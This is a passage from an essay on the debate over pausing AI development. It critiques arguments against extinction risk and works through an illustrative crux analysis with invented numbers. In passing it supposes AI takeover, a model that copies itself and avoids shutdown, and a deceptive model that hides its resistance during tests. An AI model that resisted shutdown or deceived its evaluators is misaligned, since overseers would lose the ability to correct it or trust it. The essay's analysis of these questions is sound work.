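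The method may underestimate disagreement about values. Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Podcast guests also have good reason to keep unpopular values to themselves. Almost anyone will agree that extinction is unacceptable, but people may still differ greatly in what they would give up to make it slightly less likely. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but this does not show that the models correctly identified where those arguments disagree. The adversarial collaboration, which used real opponents instead of language models, also found that most disagreements were about what AI will do and how it will develop. This makes the main result more credible.

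### Arguments against existential risk

Critics can also examine a position without asking who benefits from it. Swoboda and colleagues did this with three popular arguments against worrying about extinction from AI, setting out each as premises and a conclusion. They say it matters little or not at all who made the arguments. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, but readers can check the premises for themselves.

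According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. People often combine this argument with the accusation that companies start such talk to escape regulation. Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, makes companies' public statements focus on the future, and leads politicians to make laws about future systems. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

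Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Politicians had not neglected present harms. California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

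Their evidence shows that present harms still received attention, but those harms might have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar legislatures that heard different amounts of such talk. The executives' sincerity would make no difference to that comparison, because the argument depends on whether the talk distracted people, regardless of whether the executives meant it to.

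A second argument is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness or malice. If so, we should work on those failings and have little need to study scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study such scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If a defender counts every possible accident as a human failing, the argument becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

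The third argument is that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. They could refuse to build it, keep weapons away from it or turn it off. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later measures would help much, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them. That conclusion depends heavily on how they define superintelligence, and a sceptic can still doubt that anyone will ever build such a system.

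Refusing to build AI is more promising, but people have to refuse in time. A pause would be one way to do that. So someone who is calm about AI because humanity can always decide not to build it has a reason to take proposals for a pause seriously, even if the people proposing one are anxious.

### What Nadia and Victor disagree about

When Victor calls Nadia anxious, he may mean that she overestimates the chance of a catastrophe, expects it too soon, forgets patients who would die waiting for new medicines, or trusts governments too much. When Nadia calls Victor greedy, she may mean that he underestimates the danger, exaggerates the benefits of speed, ignores people not yet born, or trusts companies too much. Together, these complaints raise five questions, and Nadia and Victor can say what would change their minds about each.

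| Question | Nadia's answer | Victor's answer | What would move Nadia | What would move Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction from AI without a pause? | 10% | 0.1% | Years of more capable models that never resist control | Independent testers find a model that copies itself and avoids shutdown |
| When could it happen? | Within 5 years | In 30 years or more | Progress on long, complex tasks levels off | AI systems start doing most AI research unaided |
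| How many lives would a year's delay cost? | 1 million | 6 million | AI-designed drugs do very well in trials | Such drugs keep failing in trials |
| Whose welfare counts? | Everyone's, including future people's | Only that of people alive now | An argument that nobody is wronged by never being born | A case where he already cares about people born after his death |
| Which institutions can we trust? | Governments could enforce a pause | Other countries would cheat | Inspectors miss a secret training run | Inspectors reliably catch secret training runs |

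Only the question about whose welfare counts is mainly moral. New data on AI would not settle it, but an argument or an example might.

The table still doesn't show which of these questions are cruxes. To find out, Nadia and Victor can change one answer at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. They might start by assuming that a pause would hold everywhere, and compare the lives it would save with the lives it would cost:

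*expected lives saved = lives at stake × chance of extinction × share of that chance the pause removes*

About 8 billion people are alive now. Suppose that counting future people, as Nadia does, makes the number of lives at stake 100 times larger. A year of extra safety research might remove a tenth of the danger if it is close, but only a hundredth if it is decades away, because researchers would be studying the wrong systems.

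Using his own answers, Victor expects the pause to save 80,000 lives (8 billion × 0.1% × 1/100) and lead to 6 million deaths. The next table shows what he should conclude if he replaced one of his answers with Nadia's.

| Answer Victor takes from Nadia | Lives saved | Lives lost | Should he support the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 6 million | No |
| Chance of extinction | 8 million | 6 million | Yes |
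| Timing | 800,000 | 6 million | No |
| Cost of delay | 80,000 | 1 million | No |
| Whose welfare counts | 8 million | 6 million | Yes |

Victor raised the subject of new medicines, but he would still oppose the pause even if Nadia won an argument about them. The chance of extinction and the welfare of future people are better topics for them to discuss.

Nadia's position is more secure, because her answers imply that the pause would save 8 billion lives, most of them in the future, and lose 1 million. Accepting any one of Victor's first four answers would not change her mind. Even if she accepted his estimate of the chance of extinction, she would still expect the pause to save 80 million lives.

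But all of this assumes that the pause would hold. If other countries secretly carried on developing AI, the pause might save nobody, and it could increase the danger by giving the lead to less careful developers. Nadia should then oppose it however frightened she is. Her position therefore depends on whether governments can enforce a pause, and evidence about inspections would do more to change her mind than any reassurance about AI. A higher estimate of the danger would change Victor's mind only if he were also convinced that a pause could work.

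The numbers are invented, and real people rarely decide by multiplying. Some would refuse outright to trade patients' lives against a small chance of extinction, which would be another moral disagreement to identify. Nadia and Victor might also find, as the forecasters did, that even the best evidence available soon would not bring them to agree. But they would know which evidence to look for, without either having had to show that the other is free of anxiety or greed.

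### Opponents who argue in bad faith

One objection is that Victor may not have a crux. A lobbyist whose client wants to stop a pause will oppose it whatever the evidence shows. If Nadia asks him what would change his mind, he can name a study that will take five years and then ask for another. She will have wasted her time and made him look open to evidence. Yampolskiy warns about opponents of this kind when he compares AI companies to tobacco companies, and supporters of a pause can behave the same way.

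Some people in the dispute probably do argue like this, but refusing to change one's mind is not enough to identify them. The forecasters had hardly changed their minds after eight weeks, even though they could describe their opponents' arguments well and many had spent far more time on the subject than any lobbyist's audience would.

A better test is to ask someone in advance what would change their mind, write the answer down, and see what they do if it happens. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that Victor is arguing in bad faith. He says he would take the danger much more seriously if independent testers found a model that avoids shutdown. They find one, and he dismisses it. If honest people break their word in this situation 20% of the time, and people arguing in bad faith do so 90% of the time, her estimate should rise from 20% to about 53%. If he then does the same over an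 unrelated question, it should rise to more than 80%.

One failure should not settle the matter, because honest people also make excuses and the test result may be less clear than expected. The same standard should apply to supporters of a pause. A campaigner might say that models resist control and then, when models comply in tests, claim that they must be hiding their resistance. She could be right, since a deceptive model could pass a test. But if she takes both resistance and obedience as evidence of danger, she should say what a safe model would do differently.

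Other signs are whether people correct an error when the correction hurts their side, and whether they tell investors the same thing they tell legislators. A company misleads at least one of these audiences if it tells investors that its next model will transform the economy and tells legislators that the same model will be too weak to need rules. None of these signs is conclusive, since a skilled lobbyist can concede small errors to gain trust, and an honest but careless person may never check for errors.

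If Nadia is confident that a lobbyist is arguing in bad faith, she should stop trying to persuade him but keep examining his argument, because it may still influence people who could change their minds. Koçak and colleagues assume that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent, but don't assume that speakers are honest, so their method can find what a lobbyist's argument depends on without his cooperation. If he argues that other countries would cheat on a pause, a legislator can ask independent experts whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. If he says that his client's unpublished data prove the models safe, the legislator can ask to see the data and give the claim very little weight until the client provides them.
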